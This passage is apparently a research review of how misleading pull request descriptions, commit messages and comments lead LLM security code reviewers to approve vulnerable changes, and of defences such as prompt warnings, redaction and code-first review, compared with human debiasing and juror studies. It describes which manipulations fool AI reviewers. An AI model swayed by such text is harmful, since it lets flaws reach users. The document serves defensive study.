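Warnings seem to work better when people know what to distrust and have something else to rely on. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* lists abstract warnings among the methods unlikely to reduce discrimination. It mentions an exception in which Jewish and Palestinian Israeli students read about naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees the world objectively. Right-wing Jewish students and Palestinian students then became more open to the other side's account of the conflict. However, this change in attitudes is weak evidence of whether a warning makes people more accurate.

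*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* tested a more specific warning. People tend to give extra weight to repeated information, even when the repetition adds nothing new. In this experiment with 95 participants, selective repetition raised the ratings of one option and lowered those of another. Some participants were warned that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests. Without this warning, the effect of repetition averaged 28 points on the study's measure. The combined results imply an effect of about 9 points with the warning.

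The warning also seems to have made people rely more on the independent information about the options, as well as less on the repetition. A second measure, of how well ratings followed the independent information, averaged 8 points without the warning, and the combined results imply about 23 with it. This looks more like people recomputing their ratings than adjusting them. The warning told them whom to distrust and why, and the rest of the information gave them another basis for their ratings.

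A warning can also help people resist false details in an account they are about to encounter. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* compared 22 people who received no warning with 21 who were warned beforehand. In a later memory test, unwarned people correctly answered 37% of the questions on details they had been misinformed about and 63% of neutral questions. Warned people correctly answered 59% and 64%, so the warning closed most of the gap.

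The warning also did little harm to people's use of true details. Accuracy on questions where the earlier details had been right was 82% without the warning and 78% with it, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a study. But the warning didn't fully protect people, who still chose the false answer 29% of the time on misleading questions, compared with 20% on neutral ones. The study is close to the kind of test needed for code reviewers because it measures how a warning affects the use of both true and false information. However, participants had to rely on memory, whereas a reviewer can look at the code again.

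### Telling developers to look for vulnerabilities

The closest human evidence on security review comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). They asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a 160-line change to a Java program that registered users for a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' sensitive data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

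One group received no instructions about security. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instructions and a checklist, which had either 22 general items or seven items tailored to the change.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the data leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
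| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Security instructions raised the share of developers who found at least one vulnerability from 24% to 72%. This roughly threefold increase is a very large effect for a short instruction. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adding a checklist brought no reliable further improvement, although both checklists contained items that pointed to the flaws.

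The developers' explanations suggest that the instruction helped by directing their attention to security, but couldn't make up for not knowing that MD5 is unsafe. Those who received no security instructions often said they had missed the data leak because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Among those who did receive them, the usual reason for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience. One developer assumed that another part of the software could configure the method. A misleading description might have given much the same false assurance.

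But this instruction gave developers a goal, not a warning about misleading text, and the experiment didn't set out to mislead them about the code's safety. Most of the developers who didn't receive it seem not to have been looking for vulnerabilities. An LLM security reviewer's operator has already asked it to find vulnerabilities, so repeating the request is unlikely to produce a similar gain.

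The study also reports only whether developers found the two flaws. Everyone reviewed the same vulnerable change, so there is no false positive rate for secure code. The instruction probably did improve detection, since developers had to identify specific flaws, not just reject the change. But it may also have led them to raise more mistaken concerns.

In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, many developers missed a common vulnerability, and a significant number of those found it after the researchers told them it was there. The experiment had no comparison group that looked again without being told. The vulnerability was also real, so the experiment can't show how developers would respond to a general warning on sound code.

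### The same code with different words around it

Some experiments with people have kept the code fixed and changed what participants were told about it, but they didn't test whether a warning would protect against misleading information. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, asked 256 students and professionals to rate how hard a short Java function was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Beforehand, participants saw either no score or a score of 3 or 8 attributed to a fictitious expert system.

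Students who read the harder of two functions rated it 4.67 on average when given the low score, 5.25 when given none and 6.22 when given the high one. Wyrich and colleagues conclude that the scores affected students and professionals alike. The evidence about professionals is weaker because only 50 took part, split among six conditions, one of which had two people. In an earlier experiment with 43 students, a made-up score displayed beside the code strongly affected ratings but not how well the students understood the code, which resembles a shift in threshold.

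*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment by Yu Huang and colleagues in which participants were more likely to reject a pull request attributed to a woman or an automated program than the same pull request attributed to a man.

Accurate earlier comments can help reviewers. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review code to test whether other reviewers' comments would bias them. Developers who saw a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally consider were more likely to find another bug of that kind. The study found no effect on their chance of finding other kinds. This supports showing reviewers true concerns, but it doesn't show what would happen if the comment were false or reassuring.

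In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed prototype tools to counter confirmation bias and tiredness in human reviewers. They evaluated the prototypes with usability tests, a questionnaire and participants' feedback. Reviewers accepted some of the techniques well, but this does not show that the techniques helped them catch more vulnerabilities.

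## Warnings and instructions to ignore metadata in LLM reviewers

An operator can warn an LLM reviewer by adding a few sentences to its prompt, which takes less work than running a separate check on every claim. At least one open-source review tool, PR-Agent, already does this. According to Shahriar and colleagues, its prompt includes a warning that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable, but they are still left in the prompt. Two research groups have tested similar wording on security reviewers. One reported a perfect score, but its experiment was weak. The other found that the effect ranged from very helpful to harmful, depending on the model.

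### Telling Copilot to ignore the metadata

In the first version of *When AI Agrees Too Much*, released in March 2026, Alexopoulos and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot to review 34 vulnerable changes that came with reassuring metadata. Copilot rejected 22, approved six and gave an unclear verdict on the other six. The researchers then asked again about the 12 it had not rejected, this time telling it to ignore the title, description and commit messages and look only at the code. Copilot rejected all 12.

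They retried only the failures, and because a model's verdict varies from run to run, some of those would disappear on a second attempt regardless of the prompt. The October version of the paper gives an idea of how many, though for different tools. After Claude Code had wrongly approved a change, 24% of its repeat reviews did not approve it, and for CodeRabbit the figure was 34%. Rejections were much more consistent, since after the tools had rejected a vulnerable change with plain metadata, only 4% of Claude Code's repeat reviews and 8% of CodeRabbit's approved it.

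At CodeRabbit's rate, about four of Copilot's 12 verdicts would have changed on a plain retry, and the chance of all 12 changing would be tiny:

0.34¹² ≈ 0.000002

Copilot's verdicts may have been less stable than that, since half of them were unclear to begin with. But even if a plain retry had a 70% chance of producing a rejection, 12 rejections in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. So the new request probably affected Copilot. A control group that received the original request twice would have shown by how much.

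It is less clear which part of the request mattered. Along with the instruction to ignore metadata, the request restated the task, which was to check whether the code changes themselves introduced any security issues. That extra emphasis could have made Copilot stricter even if it kept using the metadata.

A more serious problem is that all 34 changes were vulnerable, so a reviewer that responded to the instruction by rejecting everything would also have scored 12 out of 12. This is plausible because most models in the paper's prompt experiment flagged nearly everything even under a neutral prompt. The researchers also didn't try the instruction on the 22 changes that Copilot had already rejected, so they couldn't tell whether it caused new misses. With only 12 cases, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

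The March version includes an even smaller test on Claude Code. After the researchers removed the description, Claude Code still didn't reject five vulnerable changes. They added the instruction for those five, and Claude Code rejected four. Once again, they didn't retry the same changes without the instruction for comparison, and some of the reviews still cited metadata that Claude Code had been instructed to ignore. The October version drops the instruction and removes the remaining text instead.

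### Two defences on eight models

Shahriar and colleagues ran a larger and more careful test with a simulated review tool. For each of eight models, they took the vulnerable C and C++ functions that the model had flagged when given no metadata. They then added misleading metadata that combined halo, framing and anchoring cues, and counted how many of these functions the model now judged "safe".

They wrote two defences for the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The weak defence is a general instruction to judge only the code's logic and control flow and to ignore metadata, comments and other context.

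The strong defence adds a warning that lists the kinds of text to distrust, including the title, description, commit messages, author and branch name. The warning says that whoever submitted the code also wrote this text, and that it may be inaccurate or adversarial. It also names particular claims, such as passed checks, that must not affect the verdict.

The table shows the share of correct detections that each model lost when it received the misleading metadata.

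| Model | No defence | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

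The strong defence beat the weak one in six of the eight models, usually by a wide margin. It removed 87% of Gemini's losses and 73% of GPT 5.2's, which is roughly compatible with Copilot's 12 out of 12 because that result is so imprecise. DeepSeek kept about half of its detections with the strong defence and only 7% with none, a big improvement, but nobody should rely on a reviewer that misleading text can still defeat half the time. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences are insufficient, which seems clearly right for the five open models.

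Even the good results may somewhat overstate how well the defences work. The strong defence names several of the kinds of claim that the metadata made, so it suited the test unusually well. An operator who writes a warning in advance doesn't know which claims will turn up. The strong defence also differs from the weak one in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether listing the kinds of text, saying who wrote them or naming the claims helped most. Nobody appears to have repeated either group's test on new code, and Liu and Gao's most promising rewording lost most of its benefit when they retested it on new code.

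The defences might also be slightly better than they look, because the researchers counted detections that became misses but not misses that became detections. A borderline function that a model happened to flag the first time might get a "safe" verdict on the second run even with no metadata, and it would still count as a loss. Without a figure for how often that happens, we can't tell how much of Gemini's remaining 5.9% is ordinary variation.

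### False positives under the defences

These figures don't measure how the defences affected reviews of code without vulnerabilities. The paper's appendix gives false positive rates for the neutral prompt and for each separate cue, but not for the combined metadata, with or without a defence. A reviewer that flagged every function would rank first in the table because it would lose no detections.

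The two models that benefited most were already close to doing that. Under the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2 flagged 86% of the patched functions, and Gemini's precision implies that it flagged about 80%. If the misleading metadata only raised GPT 5.2's threshold, losing a third of its detections would lower its detection rate from 90% to about 60%. The same shift would lower its false positive rate, on sound functions with the same metadata, from 86% to about 52%. A defence that only moved the threshold back would restore both the detections and the false positives.

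The strong defence tells the model not to infer that code is safe from anything in the surrounding text, but it has no equally explicit rule against inferring that code is dangerous. A model could therefore comply by becoming more suspicious of every change, including honest ones. The weak defence rules out influence in either direction, but it also worked less well. Without false positive rates, we can't tell whether the strong defence made models better at ignoring misleading text or mainly made them more likely to flag code.

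### Why the defences may have harmed Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the fewest detections of any model with no defence, but it lost more with the weak defence and more again with the strong one. The percentages correspond to 52, 69 and 81 lost detections out of 330. Regardless of which functions were lost in both conditions, a rise from 52 to 81 would happen by chance about 1% of the time or less. That is enough to take seriously, though it isn't overwhelming, because Claude is the odd one out among eight models. The smaller rise under the weak defence might be due to chance.

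Shahriar and colleagues also found that combining the cues made them less effective against Claude. It lost 17.0%, 23.0% and 33.0% of its detections with the separate cues, but 15.8% with all three together. The three possible pairs caused losses of 16.4% to 22.1%. Each pair did less damage than the stronger of its two cues did alone, so the researchers suggest that the cues dilute one another. This helps explain why the undefended figure is so low. The tests didn't involve the defences, so any explanation of why the defences made things worse is conjecture.

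One possibility is that Claude treats suspicious metadata as a reason to distrust the code, and that an instruction to ignore the metadata takes this reason away. Claude Code's rejection of a change because its description contradicted the code gives this some indirect support. So does *SEVRA-BENCH*, where Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly called out an attempt to deceive it in about a quarter of its reviews, while no other model did so in more than 10%. This would also explain the low figure for the combined cues, since several reassurances at once may look more suspicious than one.

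One weakness of this explanation is that the strong defence warns the model that the text may be adversarial, which ought to preserve its suspicion. For the explanation to hold, the model would have to give more weight to the instruction not to be influenced than to the warning. Opus 4.7 is also a different model from Sonnet 4.6.

Alternatively, the defences may reduce detections regardless of the metadata. Both tell the model to base its assessment solely on the code's logic and control flow. Claude might take this as a demand for firmer proof and stop flagging functions whose safety depends on how other parts of the program use them. Running the defences with plain metadata would help to separate these explanations. If Claude still lost detections, the instruction itself would be raising its threshold for flagging code. If it lost them only when the metadata was misleading, it would be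 more likely that the defences had made it ignore a useful warning sign.

### How this compares with people

The human studies also suggest that telling people whom to distrust and why helps, whereas merely naming the misleading item did not make warnings about anchors more effective. The strong defence resembles the warning about speakers with vested interests because it explains who wrote the text, and the model can still rely on the code. But Wilson and Brekke's conditions for a successful correction include knowing the size of the bias, which neither defence tells the model.

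Studies of people and models report their results differently, which makes models look more erratic. The human experiments mostly give group averages, while Shahriar and colleagues report each model separately, with 148 to 387 detections each. If a warning helped most people, did nothing for some and misled a few, the group average would show a moderate benefit. So some people may well be unaffected by a warning, like Llama 4, or do worse with one, like Claude, without this showing in the averages.

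In the human experiments where correction went wrong, people often overcorrected. A judge who overcorrected for a reassuring description would flag more code, but Claude flagged less, so its change doesn't look like overcorrection, at least not the obvious kind. Petty and Wegener's account is still compatible with this, because it holds that people correct against whatever bias they believe they have. If the metadata had been making Claude more suspicious, correcting for its influence would make Claude less suspicious.

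An operator can't choose a warning based on its average effect, because the same sentences that restored most of the detections Gemini had lost did almost nothing for Llama 4. Someone who switches a review tool to a new model would need to test the warning again.

### Anti-bias instructions in hiring and admissions

Researchers have tested anti-bias instructions on language models in other decisions, especially hiring. A candidate's race or gender has no legitimate bearing on whether to interview them, so a fair model should treat otherwise identical applications alike. In this respect, hiring is a cleaner test than code review, where a description can be real evidence about the change.

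*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions in simple hiring prompts and found that they reduced measured bias to near zero in every model. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With the same instructions in place, interview rates differed between groups by up to 15%, depending on the model, the company details and the instruction.

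Asking the models to reason step by step removed the bias in that setting, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Anyone who had run only the test without that second instruction would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning worked. Shahriar and colleagues tested their defences on single functions with a fixed metadata format, so a reviewer working through a whole project with its own guidelines might respond differently.

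*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that fairness instructions could make bias worse. On the paper's measure, Gemma, an open model from Google, had a racial bias score of 13.5 in university admissions. A simple fairness prompt raised the score by 45%, and one labelled "Illegal" raised it by 70%. In hiring, each prompt more than doubled the score from its starting value of 8.6.

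More emphatic prompts seemed to reduce Gemma's bias in admissions, but they did so by sharply lowering the number of applicants it accepted. In hiring, Gemma went from accepting about 64% of candidates to rejecting all of them, which treats all groups equally but makes the model useless.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, although it uses old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both. Five models estimated a salary for every version. One prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter with no training in reducing bias, and another described it as a senior expert who used standardised methods and had received ethics or fairness training.

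In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The fairness-trained role made the gap larger in some models and smaller in others. The two roles also differed in experience and working methods, so this isn't a pure test of a fairness instruction. But it does show that describing a model as trained in fairness doesn't reliably make its estimates fair.

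The résumés differed in wording as well as in the candidate's name and pronouns. Male versions used words such as "decisive" and female versions used words such as "empathetic", so a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models separated the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimate in every model and both roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it detectably in three models in the ordinary role, but in only one in the fairness-trained role.

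That pattern could be chance, but if it's real, it suggests that such prompts work better against an obvious cue than against the general tone of a description. A code reviewer might similarly disregard an author's job title but still be influenced by a confident explanation of why the change is harmless.

Earlier studies don't settle the question either. Keita and colleagues cite one in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled candidates, and another in which such instructions hid bias at the surface.

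### Newer reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of newer security reviewers with and without a warning. *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, a benchmark from August 2026, has the closest rules. Its task definition treats everything the contributor controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests, and requires the reviewer to verify their claims against the code. It also includes harmless pull requests, which a fair test of a warning would need. But because distrust is part of the task, the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of adding a warning.

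*SEVRA-BENCH* shows how some newer models behave without any warning. It tested eight review agents on about 1,000 vulnerable changes, using a single prompt that didn't mention security. When descriptions made emotional or urgent appeals, DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80% of the changes, while Grok Code Fast rejected 10%. A warning about emotional pressure could therefore help Grok Code Fast a great deal but DeepSeek V4-Flash only a little.

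The two hardest agents to mislead, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, seem to have resisted in different ways. Opus 4.7 often said that it had noticed an attempt to deceive it. GPT-5.5 said so in fewer than 1% of cases, but it investigated more than the other agents and rejected many changes because the description didn't match the code. A model may therefore be able to resist deception without suspecting it, as long as it checks the description against the code. This fits Liu and Gao's finding that their models could refute most false assurances when asked to check them. If models are misled mainly because they don't check, a warning will help only as far as it gets them to check.

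Claims that can't be checked from the repository, such as a statement that colleagues have already approved the change, were among the most effective in the benchmark. GLM-5 did worst on descriptions that claimed earlier approval. Of the changes it let through with those descriptions, it correctly rejected more than 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. A warning might be most useful here, because the reviewer can't check the claim and can only decline to rely on it.

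An instruction to ignore the metadata makes the reviewer disregard even claims it could check. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected changes because their descriptions mentioned tests that weren't there, and a reviewer that ignored the description would miss that. Telling the reviewer to treat each claim as unproven and look for evidence in the code would still let it catch these false claims. The strong defence mixes the two approaches, warning that the text may be adversarial and instructing the reviewer not to let it affect the verdict. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches separately on both vulnerable and sound changes.

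## Memory: ignoring text that has been read, and removing it

A reviewer told to ignore metadata is supposed to give the verdict it would have given if it hadn't read the metadata. Judges give much the same instruction to jurors who have heard something they shouldn't have, and most of the evidence from psychological studies suggests that people can follow it only in part. The operator of a language model can also run the review again without the metadata.

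### How corrected information lingers

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that might have started in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read that the closet had been empty. A control group read only that it was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group was more likely to attribute the fire to flammable materials.

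*I know It’s false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports a very large difference, 1.52 standard deviations, between people who read the claim and its correction and people who never read the claim. This difference measures the influence that remained after the correction. In later experiments of this kind, a retraction has typically cut references to the false information by half at most.

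Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and again found the effect. With groups of 21 and 23, they could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so their result is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

One explanation is that a correction doesn't erase the original claim. Both stay in memory, and a question about the fire can bring the false claim back automatically. The person then has to recall the correction to counter it, and sometimes recalls it too weakly or not at all.

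Johnson and Seifert found that correcting a claim immediately worked no better than correcting it later. Students kept using the discredited information when it offered a cause, but not when the text mentioned it only in passing. Giving them another plausible cause reduced their use of it more than simply denying the original one.

A pull request description often supplies a cause in this sense, because it explains why a check was removed. A human reviewer who learns that the explanation is false, but gets no other, may fall back on it to account for the missing check. Learning that the team originally added the check to fix a vulnerability would give the reviewer an alternative explanation.

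Corrections may also spread the claims they correct. Laurent and colleagues describe two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group's message said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. The control group then referred to those materials as often as the group that had read the false claim and its correction. The correction may have worked completely on the people who read the claim, or mentioning the materials may have been enough to suggest them to the control group. If the mention was enough, an instruction that lists false claims to disregard could also suggest those claims.

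### Evidence that jurors must disregard

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts towards the side it favoured. Telling jurors to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect, whether that side was the prosecution or the defence. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

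*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two popular explanations for why telling jurors to disregard evidence can backfire. Trying to suppress a thought can make people more sensitive to it, especially when they are struggling to follow a complicated trial. People may also resent being told what they can consider, and so focus more on the forbidden evidence. In a University of Chicago study from the 1950s, mock jurors awarded higher damages when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about the insurance and nobody objected.

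Another possibility is that jurors have already used the evidence to make sense of the case by the time the judge rules on it. For example, it may have changed how they understood a witness, and ignoring the evidence itself wouldn't undo that.

Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that the usual pessimism about these instructions goes too far. In the 33 mock-jury studies he lists, instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. Several studies compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which tests whether an instruction works perfectly. Testing whether it works at all requires a group that hears the evidence and gets no instruction. Other studies used instructions that made little sense, or treated a statistically insignificant result as proof that an instruction had no effect.

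Sklansky also cites an experiment in which an instruction to disregard evidence changed the verdicts of mock jurors who deliberated, but not their beliefs about guilt. People can evidently follow a rule about what counts towards a verdict without forgetting the evidence or becoming less convinced by it.

Sandberg and colleagues ran the fuller comparison that Sklansky wanted. They added four things to the judge's instruction: a reason to suspect the motives behind the evidence, a substantive reason for excluding it, a commitment to disregard such evidence, and a request for advice to future jurors. Mock jurors who received all four convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups, including one that never heard the evidence. The additions may therefore have made jurors overcorrect for the evidence instead of just ignoring it.

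In Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, 1,432 Americans judged an invented theft case. Hearing an unauthorised, inadmissible wiretap made them much more likely to find the defendant guilty. Four kinds of instruction reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. One of them offered a bonus for giving the same verdict as most people who hadn't heard the wiretap.

Engel and colleagues expected a previous conviction to sway people too, but in several attempts it never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely. An instruction to disregard the conviction therefore had little or nothing to correct. Similarly, a code reviewer that ignores a description when told to may have been ignoring it already, and only a test without the instruction would show whether it was.

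### Blinding and sequential unmasking

The more dependable remedy for people is blinding, which means keeping the information from them. In a blinded medical trial, the doctors who assess patients don't know who received the drug. Courts do something similar when judges rule on evidence before the trial, so that jurors never hear what is excluded. If jurors hear it anyway, the most cautious response is a mistrial and a new trial with a different judge and jury, but courts are very reluctant to order one because of the cost.

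Blinding is harder when the person judging the evidence will eventually need the hidden information. Forensic scientists have proposed a procedure for this called sequential unmasking, originally for DNA analysis. A sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, and the analyst then has to decide which faint signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept a faint signal because the suspect's DNA would produce it, and dismiss another because it wouldn't.

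Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile, then compares the two. In later versions, the analyst may revise the original interpretation but must document the change and the reason. Someone else, often called a case manager, holds the information back until the analyst needs it.

This procedure controls when the analyst sees information, so nobody has to forget anything. It also leaves a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the suspect's profile, so others can check whether the profile changed how the analyst interpreted the earlier evidence. Its weakness is that if a detective mentions the profile too early, the laboratory can find another analyst but can't make the first one forget it.

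### What stands in for memory in a model

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, hold what it learned in training, and reviewing code doesn't normally change them. Information about the current task is in the context, which is the text the application sends and whatever the model has written so far. The model writes its answer in small pieces and can draw on the whole context for each one. A description at the top of the prompt is still there, word for word, when the model writes its verdict.

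The leading explanation of continued influence in people doesn't carry over directly to models. A juror may remember a claim and fail to recall the correction, whereas a model has both in its context. If the model relies on a description despite an instruction to ignore it, it has given the description too much weight rather than forgotten the instruction. But the description also stays in the context, along with any notes the model has written under its influence.

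A model's context normally disappears when a call ends. If the operator sends the same code again without the description, the model starts with the same weights and a context that never contained the description. The operator therefore gets back the same reviewer as it was before it read the misleading text, whereas a court can only replace a jury with a different one. The operator can also easily measure the neutral baseline for each change, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

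A new call doesn't erase what a model learned in training, however. A model that saw a project's code or an account of a famous vulnerability in training may recognise it in a review, no matter what the operator removes from the prompt. This matters in tests that reuse publicly reported flaws, because a model might reject the code only because it recognises it, and would have missed a new flaw of the same kind.

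Stored notes further weaken the contrast with people. Many agent systems save summaries or lessons from one session and load them into later ones. Suppose an outside contributor writes in a description that another service already filters a certain input, and an agent saves this as a fact about the project. The claim could influence a review months later, with no record that the contributor was its only source.

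Copies can also survive within a single review, for instance in the summary that Qodo Merge can feed into its own review. Claude Code can look through a project's history and might find a commit message that someone removed from the prompt. An operator who wants a fresh start has to find and remove these copies too.

### Removing the metadata

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the March version of *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested redaction on Claude Code. The researchers used 17 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities into copies of ten real projects, with metadata that presented the changes as safe. Claude Code approved 16 of them, some only after the researchers had revised the description.

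The researchers then removed the description but left the commit message and the comments in the code. Claude Code rejected 11 of the 16. In two of the other five cases, it praised a code comment that came with the change, so the remaining text may still have influenced it. When the researchers also added the instruction, described earlier, to ignore the metadata, Claude Code rejected 15.

The paper gives two figures for the combined recovery, and they use different denominators:

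15/16 = 93.75%

16/17 ≈ 94.1%

Only the 15 out of 16 figure measures recovery. The other figure includes a change that Claude Code had rejected all along, so there was no missed detection to recover. Mitropoulos and colleagues think Claude Code rejected it because the commit that originally fixed the flaw was labelled a critical security fix. If so, the project's history gave the reviewer a rival explanation of the code, much as Johnson and Seifert's students benefited from being given another cause for the fire, though this is only one case.

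The October version tested CodeRabbit as well and relied on redaction alone. The table shows how many vulnerable changes each tool still accepted.

| Metadata shown to the reviewer | Claude Code (17 changes) | CodeRabbit (16 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata (neutral baseline) | 1 | 3 |
| Misleading metadata, nothing removed | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message removed | 1 | 4 |
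| Description and code comments removed | 1 | 4 |
| All three removed | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 accepted changes. Also removing the commit message and comments restored it in 12 more. The remaining four had also passed with plain metadata, so full redaction restored the neutral verdict in all 28 cases where the misleading text had changed it. With only 28 cases, the true rate could still be as low as about 88%.

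This success is not very surprising, because once all the misleading text is gone, the tool reads nearly the same material as at baseline and should reach nearly the same verdicts. The result mainly confirms that the researchers had found every route by which the text reached the tool.

Partial redaction was much less dependable, and its effect differed between the tools. Removing the description restored 12 of 17 detections for Claude Code but only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. In four cases, Claude Code accepted a change when it could see both the commit message and the comments, but rejected it when either was missing. CodeRabbit still accepted one change based on the comments alone and a different one based on the commit message alone. A team therefore can't assume that one field causes all the harm.

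Liu and Gao report a similar result from *ALIBI* (2026), a study of misleading code comments. Isolating the code from comments that can't be verified protected reviewers better than telling them to distrust comments.

In both versions of their paper, Mitropoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on vulnerable changes, so the results can't show whether redaction also makes reviewers reject sound changes more often.

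### What redaction costs

Removing a description also removes the explanation of the change's purpose. Suppose a developer deletes a length check because the team has moved it into a shared function. A reviewer that reads the description knows where to look for the new check. An agent that can search the project may still find it without the description, but a reviewer that sees only the diff will probably either flag a sound change or guess. Mitropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing without metadata conflicts with common workflows in which descriptions provide essential context.

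Removing code comments is even harder to justify. *ALIBI* rejects removing all of them, because earlier research found that comments help language models detect vulnerabilities. It instead proposes a filter, in which a separate model checks whether the visible code is enough to verify each comment and removes the comments it can't verify. This is a sensible compromise, but the filter would remove some honest comments along with the false ones. For example, a comment about how another service behaves may be useful precisely because the visible code can't show it.

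Redaction also hides claims that the code contradicts, and some reviewers treat such a contradiction as a reason to reject a change. Removing reassuring text does not always help, either. In Liu and Gao's experiments, leaving out a tool's assurances did not restore detection.

Whether redaction is worthwhile depends on how often descriptions mislead the reviewer, how often they clear up a false alarm, and what each error costs. Let *p* be the share of all changes in which a misleading description would hide a flaw that the reviewer would otherwise catch. Let *q* be the share in which an honest description would prevent a false alarm. If a missed flaw costs *L* and a false alarm costs *F*, redaction reduces the total cost when

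*p* × *L* > *q* × *F*

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 5%, for example, a missed flaw must do more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. These percentages are invented, and nobody appears to have measured either one in a working project. The condition is easier to meet for code that handles passwords or payments than for a change to a page's layout. It is also easier to meet for unknown contributors, whose descriptions are more likely to be dishonest than a colleague's.

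A team could remove the metadata from the security review and keep it in a separate review of whether the change does what it should. This would require an extra model call, and a person would have to check the description to resolve some false alarms.

### Reviewing the code before the description

Sequential unmasking could keep some of the description's value. In the first call, the model reviews the code without any metadata and records a verdict, with the lines that support it. In the second, it receives the description and that verdict, and decides whether anything should change. The operator acts as the case manager, withholding the description until the first verdict is recorded.

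If the description is already in the prompt, asking the model to judge the code first isn't enough, because the description is still available at every step of that judgement. Putting the description after the code doesn't solve this either. Most language models process text from left to right, so a later description can't affect how the model processes the code itself, but the model writes its verdict after reading both and can still use the description.

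*ALIBI* includes both arrangements among its proposed defences. In one, the model must reach a verdict from the code alone within a single call, and may revise it only if it finds a genuine mistake in its reasoning. In the other, stricter one, a separate call analyses the code with the comments removed and passes its analysis on. Only the stricter version resembles blinding, because the model in the single call has already read the comments and must set them aside, like a juror told to disregard evidence.

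A code-first review can help only when the first verdict is correct, which is why judging the function first helped so little in Liu and Gao's experiments. It may help more with the tools that Mitropoulos and colleagues tested, which rejected 29 of the 33 vulnerable changes when the metadata was plain. However, after removing the description, the researchers never showed it again to a reviewer that had already rejected the change, so we don't know how many correct verdicts would have stayed the same.

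If the reviewer can freely reverse a rejection after reading the description, a persuasive description may win approval just as it did before. But honest explanations can't clear up false alarms if the reviewer can never reverse a rejection. A reasonable compromise is to let the description direct the reviewer to other code, and to have the reviewer withdraw a concern only when that code resolves it. In the example of the deleted length check, the reviewer would have to find the shared function and confirm that it tests the length. If the claim is about something outside the project, the concern would stay open for a person to settle.

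Keeping both verdicts would also show the team which changes the reviewer cleared only after reading the contributor's account. A false assurance would do the most damage in those cases, so a person with limited time could start with them.

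## Motivation: stakes, effort and the wish to be accurate

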